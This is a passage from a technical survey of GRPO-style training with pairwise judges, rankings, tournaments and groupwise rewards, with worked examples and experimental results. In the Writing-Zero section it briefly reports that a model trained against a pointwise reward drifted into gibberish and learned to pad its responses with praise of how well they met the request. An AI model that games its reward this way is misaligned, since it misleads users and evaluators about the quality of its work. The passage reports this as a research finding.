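Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the larger spread of win rates, which range from 0 to 1 while pointwise scores cluster. But GRPO rescales win rates too, so their larger spread before rescaling cannot explain the improvement. They also note that HPSv2 had more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward and broke down sooner. That fits their explanation, but the two reward models also differ in their biases. All eight images for a prompt started from the same noise, which probably made them more alike and may have added to the clustering.

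The comparison between Pref-GRPO and the pointwise runs changes both the judge and the form of the reward. Wang, Li and colleagues partly separated these changes with an additional run that kept UnifiedReward, the judge from the pointwise runs, and changed only the form of the reward. They scored each image with UnifiedReward, compared the scores pair by pair, and trained on the resulting win rates.

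That change added 0.70 points on UniGenBench. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14, or 88% of the total gain over the UnifiedReward run. On GenEval, the switch accounted for 74% of the gain. The gains in text and logic also suggest that most of the improvement came from the judge, since a judge that reasons about an image is more likely to notice a misspelled word or a missed condition.

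The form of the reward seems to have mattered more for stability. The dark drift was much weaker when the generator trained on win rates from UnifiedReward scores, and Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilizing factor. A plausible explanation is that win rates limit the effect of outliers. In a strictly ranked group of eight, an unusually dark image with an unusually high score gets an advantage of at most 1.53, instead of up to 2.65. However, the evidence for reduced drift is a reward curve and sample images. There is also no control run in which the reasoning judge scores each image alone, so the 5.14 points could come from the comparison, the reasoning, or a better model.

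The researchers also tried Pref-GRPO with CLIP as a second reward. UniGenBench rose to 70.02, while all four image-quality measures fell slightly.

### Ranks taken from pointwise scores

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, apply the same idea to language models. They argue that a reward model trained on pairs learns which response is better but not by how much, so training should use only the order of its scores. GOPO scores each output once, which takes G calls to a pointwise reward model. It then sorts the outputs and assigns

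Aᵢ = 2 − (rankᵢ − 1) × 4/(G − 1),

where the best output has rank 1. For four outputs the advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give these numbers, and so do scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05. The output that scored 3 in the first group would get an advantage of zero from GRPO, but GOPO gives it 0.67 because two outputs did worse.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks such as summarization and chat, with eight outputs per prompt. GOPO earned higher rewards than GRPO throughout. In the 8-billion-parameter summarization run, it matched GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts after only 100 steps. A language model judging the two checkpoints preferred GOPO's 52% of the time, so GOPO had reached about the same quality sooner.

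Some of that speed may come from larger advantages rather than from ranks. GOPO's advantages are the ordinary win-rate advantages multiplied by a constant, 1.49 for groups of four and 1.31 for groups of eight. Larger advantages make the penalty for drifting from the reference model relatively weaker, and Choi and colleagues report that GOPO does drift faster. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would show how much of the lead comes from this scaling. The small effect of score-based win rates in the Pref-GRPO experiment is another reason for caution about crediting ranks, although that experiment used images and a different reward model.

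Converting scores into ranks takes negligible extra computation, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores. If the reward model scores a fluent mistranslation above an accurate translation, the ranking contains the same error. GOPO also requires a strict order. If all outputs in a group have the same score and the software breaks the ties arbitrarily, the group produces a full-size update in a random direction.

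### One ranking in a single call

A common way to turn a joint ranking into rewards is

rᵢ = 1 − rankᵢ/(G − 1),

with rank 0 for the best output and G − 1 for the worst. An output with rank k is better than G − 1 − k others, so this reward is exactly the win rate it would have if the judge compared all pairs and kept to the same order. For G = 4 the rewards are again 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from one call instead of six.

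Converting ranks into evenly spaced rewards discards the size of the gaps between candidates, even if the judge could estimate it. GRRM, the translation judge described earlier, avoids this because it ranks the candidates and then scores each one. Its scores can put three good translations close together and a bad one far below.

### Tournaments

An AI agent that plans a trip may produce pages of reasoning, searches and tool results before its answer, so comparing every pair of outputs or ranking them all in one call takes a lot of compute. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested tournaments, which compare two outputs at a time but skip most pairs.

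Their preferred format is a seeded knockout:

1. The model produces one output by always choosing its most probable next token. This output is the anchor. It produces the other G − 1 outputs by ordinary random sampling.
2. The judge compares each sampled output with the anchor and gives both a score. The scores determine the seeding, with the anchor's own score averaged over its comparisons.
3. The outputs enter a knockout bracket, with the top seed against the bottom seed. The winner of each match advances.
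4. Outputs that go further rank higher. Average scores from earlier matches decide the order among outputs that went out in the same round.
5. The formula from the previous subsection converts ranks into rewards.

Seeding matters because an unlucky draw can distort the ranking. If A and B are the best two of four outputs and meet in the first round, B can finish no higher than third, and its advantage falls from 0.45 to −0.45 or lower. The anchor also introduces a small irregularity, because the argument behind the update requires random samples from the model and the anchor is not one.

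Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on travel planning with each of five formats. A Swiss-system tournament compares outputs with equal records and eliminates none. Double elimination removes an output after two losses. The last column gives the average share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which two judge models preferred the trained model's plan to a reference plan. That share was 16.4% before this training.

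| Format | Comparisons | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | Preferred, trained at G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output against the anchor | G − 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | (G/2) × log₂ G | 4 | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 2G − 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 2G − 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | G(G − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The judge compares each pair in both orders, so each comparison takes two calls. A seeded knockout takes as many calls as judging every pair in groups of four, half as many in groups of eight and a quarter as many in groups of 16.

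With 250 test queries, the sampling error on each percentage is about three points. The knockout and the all-pairs format are indistinguishable at that precision, which supports using the knockout because it needs fewer comparisons. The results are too imprecise for a firm ranking of the formats in between. Group size had a clearer effect. With the seeded knockout, the share rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for eight and 41.8% for 16.

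Zhang and colleagues also report a large lead over pointwise rewards. ArenaRL reached 41.8%, while ordinary GRPO stayed at 16.4%. But the pairwise judge received the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, while the pointwise judge received only the answer, so some of the lead may come from this extra information. Qwen3-Max also judged both the training and, with one other model, the final test. The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, so the lead is unlikely to reflect only Qwen3-Max's preferences.

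*ArenaFlow* (2026), a later method for agents on open-ended tasks, keeps both the seeded knockout and the conversion from ranks to rewards.

### Comparison with one reference

The form of pairwise comparison that needs the fewest comparisons, G − 1, uses one output from the group as a reference for the rest. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model for creative writing. Its method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks the reference at random from each new group. An output's advantage is 1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise, with no further normalization.

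Suppose the true order is again A, B, C, D, and the method picks B as the reference. Then A gets 1, and C and D both get −1, although C is better than D. B also gets −1 if the formula applies to the reference itself, since B cannot outscore itself. If the method picks C instead, A and B both get 1.

A single group therefore gives a coarse signal, but averaged over all four possible references, the outputs receive 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. These rewards are equally spaced, as win rates are, and their mean is −0.25 rather than zero because the reference receives −1. By the baseline argument from the first section, this shift adds noise but does not change the average update.

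BRPO gives little information when the reference is among the best or worst in its group, because almost every output then gets the same reward. Jia, Yang and colleagues discard a group if the absolute value of the sum of its rewards exceeds 0.6 × G. In a strictly ordered group of 16, this happens for seven of the 16 possible references. Each group takes 15 comparisons and only nine in 16 groups are kept, so BRPO needs about 27 comparisons on average for each usable group. That is far fewer than the 120 needed to compare all pairs and close to the 30 for a seeded knockout.

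*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a similar procedure for storytelling. It also picks a random output from the group, sets its reward to 0 and has a reward model score each of the other outputs against it.

The Writing-Zero experiments compared BRPO and its pairwise judge with GRPO and a pointwise reward model, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The pointwise run began to produce gibberish, but it still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, compared with 8.29 for the BRPO run. On the researchers' own test set, scored by a reward model that tracked human ratings, the pointwise run scored 2.83 and the BRPO run 3.84. The pointwise model also learned to praise its own work. Its responses included an average of 417 units of text explaining how well they met the request, compared with 58 for BRPO.

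The pairwise judge did better in this comparison despite being less accurate. On two sets of human preferences about writing, it picked the preferred text 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the pointwise model. Accuracy on a fixed set of texts is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward holds up when a model trains against it. The pairwise judge's lead was smaller when the researchers started from a model that already had supervised training. Human evaluators then preferred the BRPO version in 28 cases and the pointwise version in 18, and rated the two equal in the other 120.

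### Ties

A judge that scores both outputs can give them the same score. Pref-GRPO's win-rate formula and ArenaRL's all-pairs formula both count only strict wins, so neither output gets credit for a tie. In BRPO, an output that ties with the reference gets −1, the same as for a loss.

Counting only wins can penalize an output merely because the judge rates it as tied with others. Suppose B beats C and D, C beats D, and A ties with all three. A's win rate is then 0, the same as D's, and its advantage is −0.90. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 1/2 and its advantage is 0. Half-wins also keep the group's average win rate at 1/2 however many ties there are.

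A judge forced to choose never produces ties, even when a pair is close. Voting can reveal close pairs, because repeated verdicts on them will split. Jia, Yang and colleagues found that eight votes raised their judge's accuracy from 57.5% to 59.2% on one set and from 54.8% to 57.6% on the other. Training with two votes per comparison, and a reward of 1 only when a response won both, raised the writing model's score only from 3.84 to 3.86.

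### Order bias

Many judges favor an output because of where it appears. Before training their own judge, Jia, Yang and colleagues showed Claude-3.5-Sonnet 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders. The model scored the first text higher about 60% of the time.

If the judge picks the first text 60% of the time, then, ignoring ties, it changes its verdict on at least one pair in five when the texts swap places. A pair that gets the same verdict in both orders has the winner first once and second once, so it contributes exactly 50%. To reach 60% overall, the pairs in which the judge picks the first text both times must outnumber those in which it picks the second text both times by 20% of all pairs. The researchers kept only the 500 of 1,000 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders.

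Position bias can rank outputs that are equally good. Suppose four outputs are of equal quality, the judge always prefers the first one it sees, and the software always shows the lower-numbered output first. The win rates are then 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are as large as they would be for a real difference in quality. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, each output wins half of its comparisons, and the advantages are correctly zero.

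The standard remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders. ArenaRL does this and then adds the two scores that each output receives. If A leads 8 to 7 in one order and trails 6 to 9 in the other, B wins 16 to 14, so ArenaRL can still pick a winner when the two orders disagree. Pref-GRPO appears to use only one order, since its timing data work out to 28 judge calls per group of eight, or one per pair.

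A developer who trains the judge can also reduce the bias through training. The Writing-Zero judge at first favored the second text, and training on pairs in both orders brought its preference close to 50%. The researchers steadied it further by reweighting correct verdicts. If 60% of the verdicts in a batch favor the first text, correct verdicts for the first text count 0.8 times and those for the second count 1.2 times. However, an even split doesn't prove that the bias is gone. A judge also averages 50% if it picks the first text in half of all pairs and the second in the other half, even when the texts in each pair are swapped. Only counting how often swapping the texts changes which one the judge prefers can reveal this.

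Random errors in the verdicts do less harm than a shared bias, such as a preference for dark images, which does not average out. When Wang, Li and colleagues reversed 10% of Pref-GRPO's verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above every pointwise run. These reversals turn an expected win rate of w into 0.1 + 0.8w, which shrinks the gaps between outputs but keeps their order on average. GRPO's normalization largely undoes the shrinkage.

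### Cycles

Verdicts on different pairs can also contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, no ranking fits all six verdicts. A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3 and D has a win rate of 0, which gives advantages of 0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. This is reasonable, because the verdicts establish only that D is the worst.

The contradiction is not visible in the results of the other procedures. If a knockout pairs A with D and B with C, then A and B reach the final and A wins. If it pairs B with D and A with C, then B and C reach the final and B wins. Which of the three gets 1.34 therefore depends on the seeding.

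| Procedure | Calls at G = 4, each pair shown once | Advantages of A, B, C, D for a strict order | Advantages with the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates over all pairs | 6 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| Seeded knockout | 6 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | The same four numbers, in an order set by the bracket |
| One joint ranking | 1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | The same four numbers, in an order the judge has to choose |
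| One reference (BRPO, with B) | 3 | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Ranks from scores (GOPO) | 4 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | Cannot occur |

Cycles are a useful warning sign, and a developer who compares all pairs can count them without further calls. If output i wins vᵢ comparisons and there are no ties, the number of three-way cycles is

G(G − 1)(G − 2)/6 − sum of vᵢ(vᵢ − 1)/2.

In the example this is 4 − 3 = 1. A judge that decides by tossing a coin produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, so a share near 25% means the verdicts are close to random. A low share does not prove the judge is good, because a judge that always prefers the lower-numbered output never produces a cycle.

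GRPO produces full-size advantages even when the judge's verdicts are random. Comparing every pair of four outputs gives six wins if there are no ties, and these cannot be split evenly, so the win rates are never all equal. The most balanced result is 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it would give these outputs advantages of 0.17 and −0.17, compared with 0.5 and −0.5 for the best and worst outputs of a strictly ordered group. If each pair were also compared in both orders and ties counted as half-wins, leaving out the division would let a group count for less when the judge cannot tell its outputs apart.

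## What training optimises when a reward depends on the whole group

Win rates, ranks and bonuses for variety all depend on the other outputs in the group. Developers usually apply the unmodified GRPO formula to such rewards. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that training then optimises a different objective from the group's total reward. The difference is harmless for win rates, but it weakens bonuses for variety and cancels them in groups of two.

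### Why the group mean stops being neutral

The argument for subtracting a baseline holds only if the baseline does not depend on the output it corrects. With pointwise rewards, the average reward of the other outputs meets this condition, because replacing one output does not change the others' rewards.

With a groupwise reward, replacing one output can change the rewards of all the others. Suppose a bonus rewards outputs for differing from each other, and a group of near-copies contains one unusual output. The unusual output gets a high bonus and also raises the bonus of every other output, since each now has one neighbor that differs from it. This raises the baseline, and subtracting the baseline removes some of the unusual output's credit for making the group more varied.

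To state this exactly, Gao and colleagues define two quantities for an output y. The first, own(y), is the average reward y earns over all the groups it could appear in. The second, ext(y), is the average total reward of the other G − 1 outputs in those groups. They call it the externality, the economists' term for an effect on others. Up to a constant factor, the expected update is then

average over outputs y of [own(y) + α × ext(y)] × ∇ log π(y | x),

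and the methods differ only in α:

| Method | α | What training raises for each output |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient of the group's total reward | 1 | The total reward of the group |
| No baseline, or one that ignores the group | 0 | The output's own reward |
| RLOO, and GRPO without the standard deviation | −1/(G − 1) | Its own reward minus the average of the others' |

The proof starts from RLOO, which multiplies each output's gradient by its own reward minus the average reward of the others. Averaged over all groups that contain y, the output's own reward is own(y) and the average reward of the others is ext(y)/(G − 1). With pointwise rewards, ext(y) is the same for every y, so its term drops out because a constant times ∇ log π averages to zero. With groupwise rewards, ext(y) varies with y, so the term stays in the update with a minus sign. GRPO's advantage is (G − 1)/G times RLOO's,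 so its update points in the same direction. The true gradient weights y by own(y) + ext(y), because making y more likely changes the total reward of the groups that contain it.

GRPO therefore penalizes an output for raising the other outputs' rewards and reinforces it for lowering them. Gao and colleagues argue that a developer might want α = 1 or α = 0, but never a negative α.

### Contests and shared bonuses

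If ties count as half-wins, the average win rate in a group is always 1/2. An output can raise its win rate only by lowering the others', so the total is constant and its true gradient is zero. This reward is meant to make outputs compete, and subtracting a fixed mean does no harm.

When a developer adds a pointwise reward to the win rates, subtracting the mean multiplies the average update from the pointwise reward by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, but doesn't change the average update from the win rates. Relative to the pointwise reward, the win rates then count for G/(G − 1) times their intended weight, which is 4/3 in groups of four and 8/7 in groups of eight.

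A diversity bonus works differently, because the distance between two outputs raises the rewards of both. The true gradient counts that distance twice, once for each output. GRPO counts it once for the output itself and then subtracts 1/(G − 1) of it for the effect on the others. The share of the bonus that survives is

(G − 2) / (2(G − 1)),

which is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. It never reaches one half, which is what training without a baseline would keep. A reward that every output in the group shares equally, such as 1 if any answer in the group is correct, disappears entirely because it makes every group a zero-variance group.

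Researchers often use bonuses of this kind. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), for example, counts how many stories in the group share a story's genre, style and tone, and uses the resulting reward in ordinary GRPO. If the identity holds, that part of the reward has less influence than its formula suggests.

### The bonus that vanishes in groups of two

Suppose each group has two outputs, and an output of quality q earns q × (1 + 2d), where d is the distance between the two, from 0 to 1. Two completely different answers of quality 0.8 (d = 1) earn 2.4 each, while two identical answers of the same quality (d = 0) earn 0.8 each. The rewards within each group are equal, so all the advantages are zero and training does not favour the varied group over the repetitive one.

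If the qualities are 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are 2.4 and 1.8 when the answers are completely different, and the advantages are 0.3 and −0.3. When the answers mean the same thing, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, and the advantages are 0.1 and −0.1. The bonus triples the push toward the better answer when the two are completely different, so a larger bonus can make the model settle on one answer sooner. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help, because in a group of two the advantages then depend only on which reward was higher.

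Gao and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that had to pick one of four options with qualities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each pick also earned a bonus equal to the share of the other picks in its group that differed from it. The theory predicts how often the model ends up choosing each option:

| Training | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
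| GRPO, G = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0% | 0% |
| No baseline, any G | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| True gradient, any G | 53.7% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 3.7% |

After 500 steps, the trained models matched these predictions closely, with differences over the four options adding up to at most 1.8 percentage points. Larger groups bring GRPO closer to training without a baseline, but not closer to the true gradient.

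The simplest remedy is to multiply the bonus coefficient by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. In the experiment, tripling the coefficient at G = 4 gave the same result as the true gradient. No coefficient works at G = 2, because the surviving share is zero.

This remedy is exact only if both outputs gain equally from the distance between them. If the reward multiplies distance by quality, the better output gains more, and no coefficient reproduces the true gradient. In exact calculations with small sets of answers, the best coefficient for such a reward recovered only 11% of the optimum at a group size of G = 2, but 89% at G = 4 and 96% at G = 8.

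### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues also propose a corrected advantage, Team-GRPO, which sets α to 1. Write R(group) for the total reward of a group, and R(group without i) for the total that the other outputs would earn if they were the whole group. Then

Aᵢ = R(group) − G/(G − 1) × R(group without i).

This equals G times the change that output i makes to the group's mean reward. The second term doesn't depend on output i, so it is a valid baseline.

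Suppose three of four outputs are copies and the fourth differs, with the bonus from the experiment and no quality reward. The copies earn 1/3 each and the different output earns 1, so the total is 2. Without the different output, the total falls to 0, so that output's advantage is 2. Without one of the copies, the remaining three outputs earn 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which also total 2, so each copy's advantage is 2 − 4/3 × 2, or about −0.67. RLOO would give the different output an advantage of 0.67 and each copy −0.22. Team-GRPO's advantages are three times as large, which is the factor the coefficient remedy requires at G = 4.

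Team-GRPO is unsuitable for win rates because it gives every output an advantage of zero. The win rates of four outputs always sum to 2. When any one output is removed and the win rates are recomputed among the other three, they always sum to 1.5, so each advantage is 2 − 4/3 × 1.5 = 0. The ordinary baseline is the better choice for a developer who wants the outputs to compete.

For rewards built from pairwise distances, Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls because it can reuse the distances already computed. A judge that scores the whole set needs G extra calls per group, one for each output left out. In exact calculations, Team-GRPO's variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times RLOO's for the groups of four or more that the researchers tested, and 5.3 times for groups of three. Using more prompts per step reduces this variance but doesn't remove GRPO's bias. Groups of two need a workaround because leaving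 one output out leaves no pair to measure. Gao and colleagues estimate the missing value from the other output and the rest of the batch.

Some earlier methods are special cases, including *SetPO* (2026), which rewards each reasoning attempt for the variety it adds to its group.

### Tests on opinions and open-ended prompts

GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the distribution of answers to them in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and the goal was for its answers to match that country's distribution. Each answer's reward was twice its share in the real survey, minus the fraction of the other outputs in the group that gave the same answer. This reward is highest on average when the model's distribution equals the survey's.

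With two outputs per group, the penalty for agreeing is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the answer's popularity, so GRPO should drive the model to the most common answer. It did. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples agreed. The table gives the squared error against the real distributions, for 510 questions not used in training:

| Method | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
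|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

Training without a baseline gave an error of 0.131, lower than GRPO's at any group size. When GRPO divided by the standard deviation, its error was still higher, at 0.508 for G = 2 and 0.207 for G = 4.

*Sample What You Say* (2026), from different researchers, also trains models to match a target distribution and reports that simpler group-based rewards fail. It criticizes GAPO, a method that penalizes answers common in their group, because GAPO counts the scored output itself when measuring how common an answer is, which biases the estimate. When Gao and colleagues tested the alternative from *Sample What You Say* with the group mean subtracted, its error was 0.096 at G = 4 and 0.073 at G = 8. The error at G = 8 is as good as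 Team-GRPO's, so the choice of estimator may matter little in larger groups if the reward is well designed.

The other main test was NoveltyBench, which draws ten answers to each open-ended prompt. It counts the distinct answers and computes a utility score that credits good answers only if they are new. The training reward was q × (1 + 2d), where d is now an output's average distance to the others in its group. Results are averages over three runs:

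| Model | Utility | Distinct answers of 10 | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model trained in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Raising the bonus coefficient from 1 to 2 lowered GRPO's count of distinct answers from 3.19 to 2.65, as expected from the two-output example. Team-GRPO mostly preserved the untrained model's variety and added little to it. It also made the first answer somewhat worse, so it would be a poor choice for a developer who needs only one good answer.

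An earlier experiment shows that a weakened bonus can still increase diversity. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each output's quality score by the share of the other outputs in its group that differed from it in meaning. They trained with GRPO in groups of eight, without dividing by the standard deviation. Llama-3.1-8B gave 5.28 distinct answers on NoveltyBench before training, 2.08 after training on quality alone and 5.49 after training on the combined reward. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, was 48.7% with quality alone and 55.2% with the combined reward.

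Gao and colleagues' GRPO run lost variety at the same group size. The form of the reward may explain the difference. Under q × (1 + 2d), an exact copy still receives its full quality score, while under Li and colleagues' product, an output that means the same as all the others receives nothing. The experiments also used different models and measures of distance.

The identity needs little outside confirmation, because a reader can check the proof and the researchers verified it by enumerating every group for small sets of answers. The practical gains are less certain. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* is a recent preprint, and no other team appears to have published a replication or a reply. Its training runs used one 9-billion-parameter model and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Such a penalty might have slowed GRPO's collapse.

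### Win rates as self-play

The total of the win rates in a group is fixed, so training cannot increase it. The other outputs in the group are samples from the current model, so an output's win rate estimates the probability that it beats a random output of that model. The model is therefore its own opponent, and the opponent changes as the model is trained. This is self-play, in which a game program improves by playing against itself.

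Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what training converges to under such a reward. If one output beats every other, training converges to that output. If preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no output is best. The solution is then what they call the Minimax Winner, a mixture of outputs that no alternative beats more than half the time.

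Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a tie counts as half a win. If the model gives A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then A's chance of winning is 55%, with 25% from ties against other copies of A and 30% from beating B. B's chance is 35% and C's is 60%, so training favors C most, although it is the rarest. As C becomes more common, B's chance of winning rises. The three chances are equal only when the model gives each answer a third of the time.

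A pointwise reward model cannot represent circular preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. When Swamy and colleagues tested such preferences over three options, self-play found the right mixture almost exactly, while training on a learned reward model typically ended with a single option.

Their guarantee applies to the average of all versions of the model during training, and the final version may still be cycling. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, circular preferences made the robot's final position move in full circles as training went on. Gao and colleagues similarly show that the contest part of a pairwise reward adds a rotation to the update, so the update is not the gradient of any objective. A developer who keeps only the last checkpoint may therefore get a model that favors whichever answer was ahead when training stopped. Swamy and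 colleagues note that a different update rule, optimistic mirror descent, can make the last version converge.

Their experiments covered small choice problems and simulated robots but no language models, so how often circular preferences disturb language-model training remains open.

### How far GRPO moves the model toward the preferred answer

Pointwise rewards can also produce self-play. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in groups of two, GRPO gives the better output an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. An output's average advantage is then its chance of beating a sample from the current model minus its chance of losing to one. In very large groups, the advantage becomes the output's reward minus the model's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the model's rewards.

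Vojnovic and Yun then ask where training stops once the penalty for drifting from the reference model balances the reward. Write β for the strength of the penalty, and x for an output's average advantage, minus the model's overall average, divided by β. At a stopping point,

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − x),

where π_ref is the reference model. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward instead. The difference arises partly because GRPO's penalty acts like the reverse of the usual divergence between the two models.

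The formula can be solved for a question with two answers and groups of two. Suppose β = 0.04, the default in a common software library when the paper was written, and the reference model gives answer A 10% of the time. If A always wins the comparison, its share rises to 96%. If A wins only 60% of comparisons, its share still rises to 82%. Because a modest preference becomes a large majority, a developer should not expect GRPO to reproduce the split of opinion in the comparisons. Reproducing it takes a reward designed for that purpose, like the one for GlobalOpinionQA.

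The formula also limits how far a stopping point can be from the self-play equilibrium. Since x must stay below 1, any output the model still produces can have an average advantage at most β above the overall average. With groups of two, β = 0.04 and no ties, such an output can beat the model's own samples at most 52% of the time. The analysis ignores clipping and doesn't show that training reaches a stopping point.

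### Win rates and the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. In a group of G outputs ranked without ties, an output's win rate is its Borda points divided by G − 1.

Reward models trained on comparisons follow the same rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) defines an output's Borda count as the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. It proves that when judges differ in ways the data don't record, a Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by this count. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) writes the count as a win rate averaged over a fixed distribution of alternatives. For win rates within a group, the alternatives come from the current model, so their distribution shifts during training.

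Training on a Borda-like reward can favor a different option from the one most voters prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on a Borda-like reward favors red, although three of the five voters prefer blue. Blue beats each of the other colors head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists not choosing such an option among the Borda rule's known failures.

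Suppose a model starts by naming red, blue and green a third of the time each and trains on win rates, with a random voter judging each comparison. Red wins 63% of the time and blue 57%, counting ties as half, so red gains at first. But red leads only because it beats green by such a wide margin. As green becomes rarer, red's lead shrinks, and once green's share is below 20%, blue has the higher win rate. Training then moves the model toward blue. A fixed reward model would keep favoring red, because its scores don't depend on how often the model names green.

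## Combining several rewards into one advantage

A developer who uses several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for readability, has to add them at some point to get a single advantage per output. Adding them before dividing by the group's standard deviation can give very different advantages from adding them afterwards.

### Four orders of operation

Write rₘ,ᵢ for the value of reward m for output i, and wₘ for the weight the developer gives that reward. Developers can combine the rewards in four ways:

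1. **Sum-then-normalize** adds the weighted rewards into a total, Rᵢ = w₁r₁,ᵢ + … + w_M r_M,ᵢ, and applies the GRPO formula to it: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).
2. **The same without the standard deviation** is Dr. GRPO applied to the total: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R).
3. **Normalize-then-sum** applies the GRPO formula to each reward and adds the weighted results: Aᵢ = sum over m of wₘ × (rₘ,ᵢ − mean(rₘ)) / std(rₘ).
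4. **Normalize-then-sum with batch normalization** takes the advantages from the third method, subtracts their mean over all prompts in the batch and divides by their standard deviation over the batch.

Suppose four outputs receive correctness rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 and style scores of 2, 8, 4 and 6, with both weights equal to 1. The totals are 3, 8, 5 and 6, with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.80.

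| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Style | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum-then-normalize | −1.39 | 1.39 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sum without the standard deviation | −2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Normalize-then-sum | −0.34 | 0.34 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Normalize-then-sum with batch normalization | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.39 |

Summing the rewards first discourages both correct answers and encourages both wrong ones. Leaving out the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

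Normalizing first puts the two rewards on the same scale. Correctness becomes 1, −1, 1 and −1, and style becomes −1.34, 1.34, −0.45 and 0.45. Output 3, which is correct and has passable style, now gets the highest advantage. But normalizing does not give correctness priority over style. Output 1 is also correct but still gets a negative advantage, because its style is further below average than its correctness is above.

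The last row depends on the rest of the batch. Here the batch contains one other group, with correctness of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and style of 8, 6, 4 and 2. The outputs in this second group get 2.34, 1.45, −1.45 and −2.34 before the batch step. The standard deviation of all eight numbers is 1.41, and dividing by it gives the row in the table. The second group still has much larger advantages than the first, because its two rewards are high for the same outputs and add up, while those in the first group mostly cancel. Sum-then-normalize would give both groups advantages of the same overall size.

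Within a single group, normalizing each reward and then summing is equivalent to taking a weighted sum. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 2.24 for style, so multiplying correctness by 4.47 before adding the two rewards would give advantages in the same proportions. The multiplier would be different on another prompt.

### Why the most variable reward dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. For sum-then-normalize, the correlation between reward m and the advantage is

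(σₘ² + Cₘ) / (σ × σₘ),

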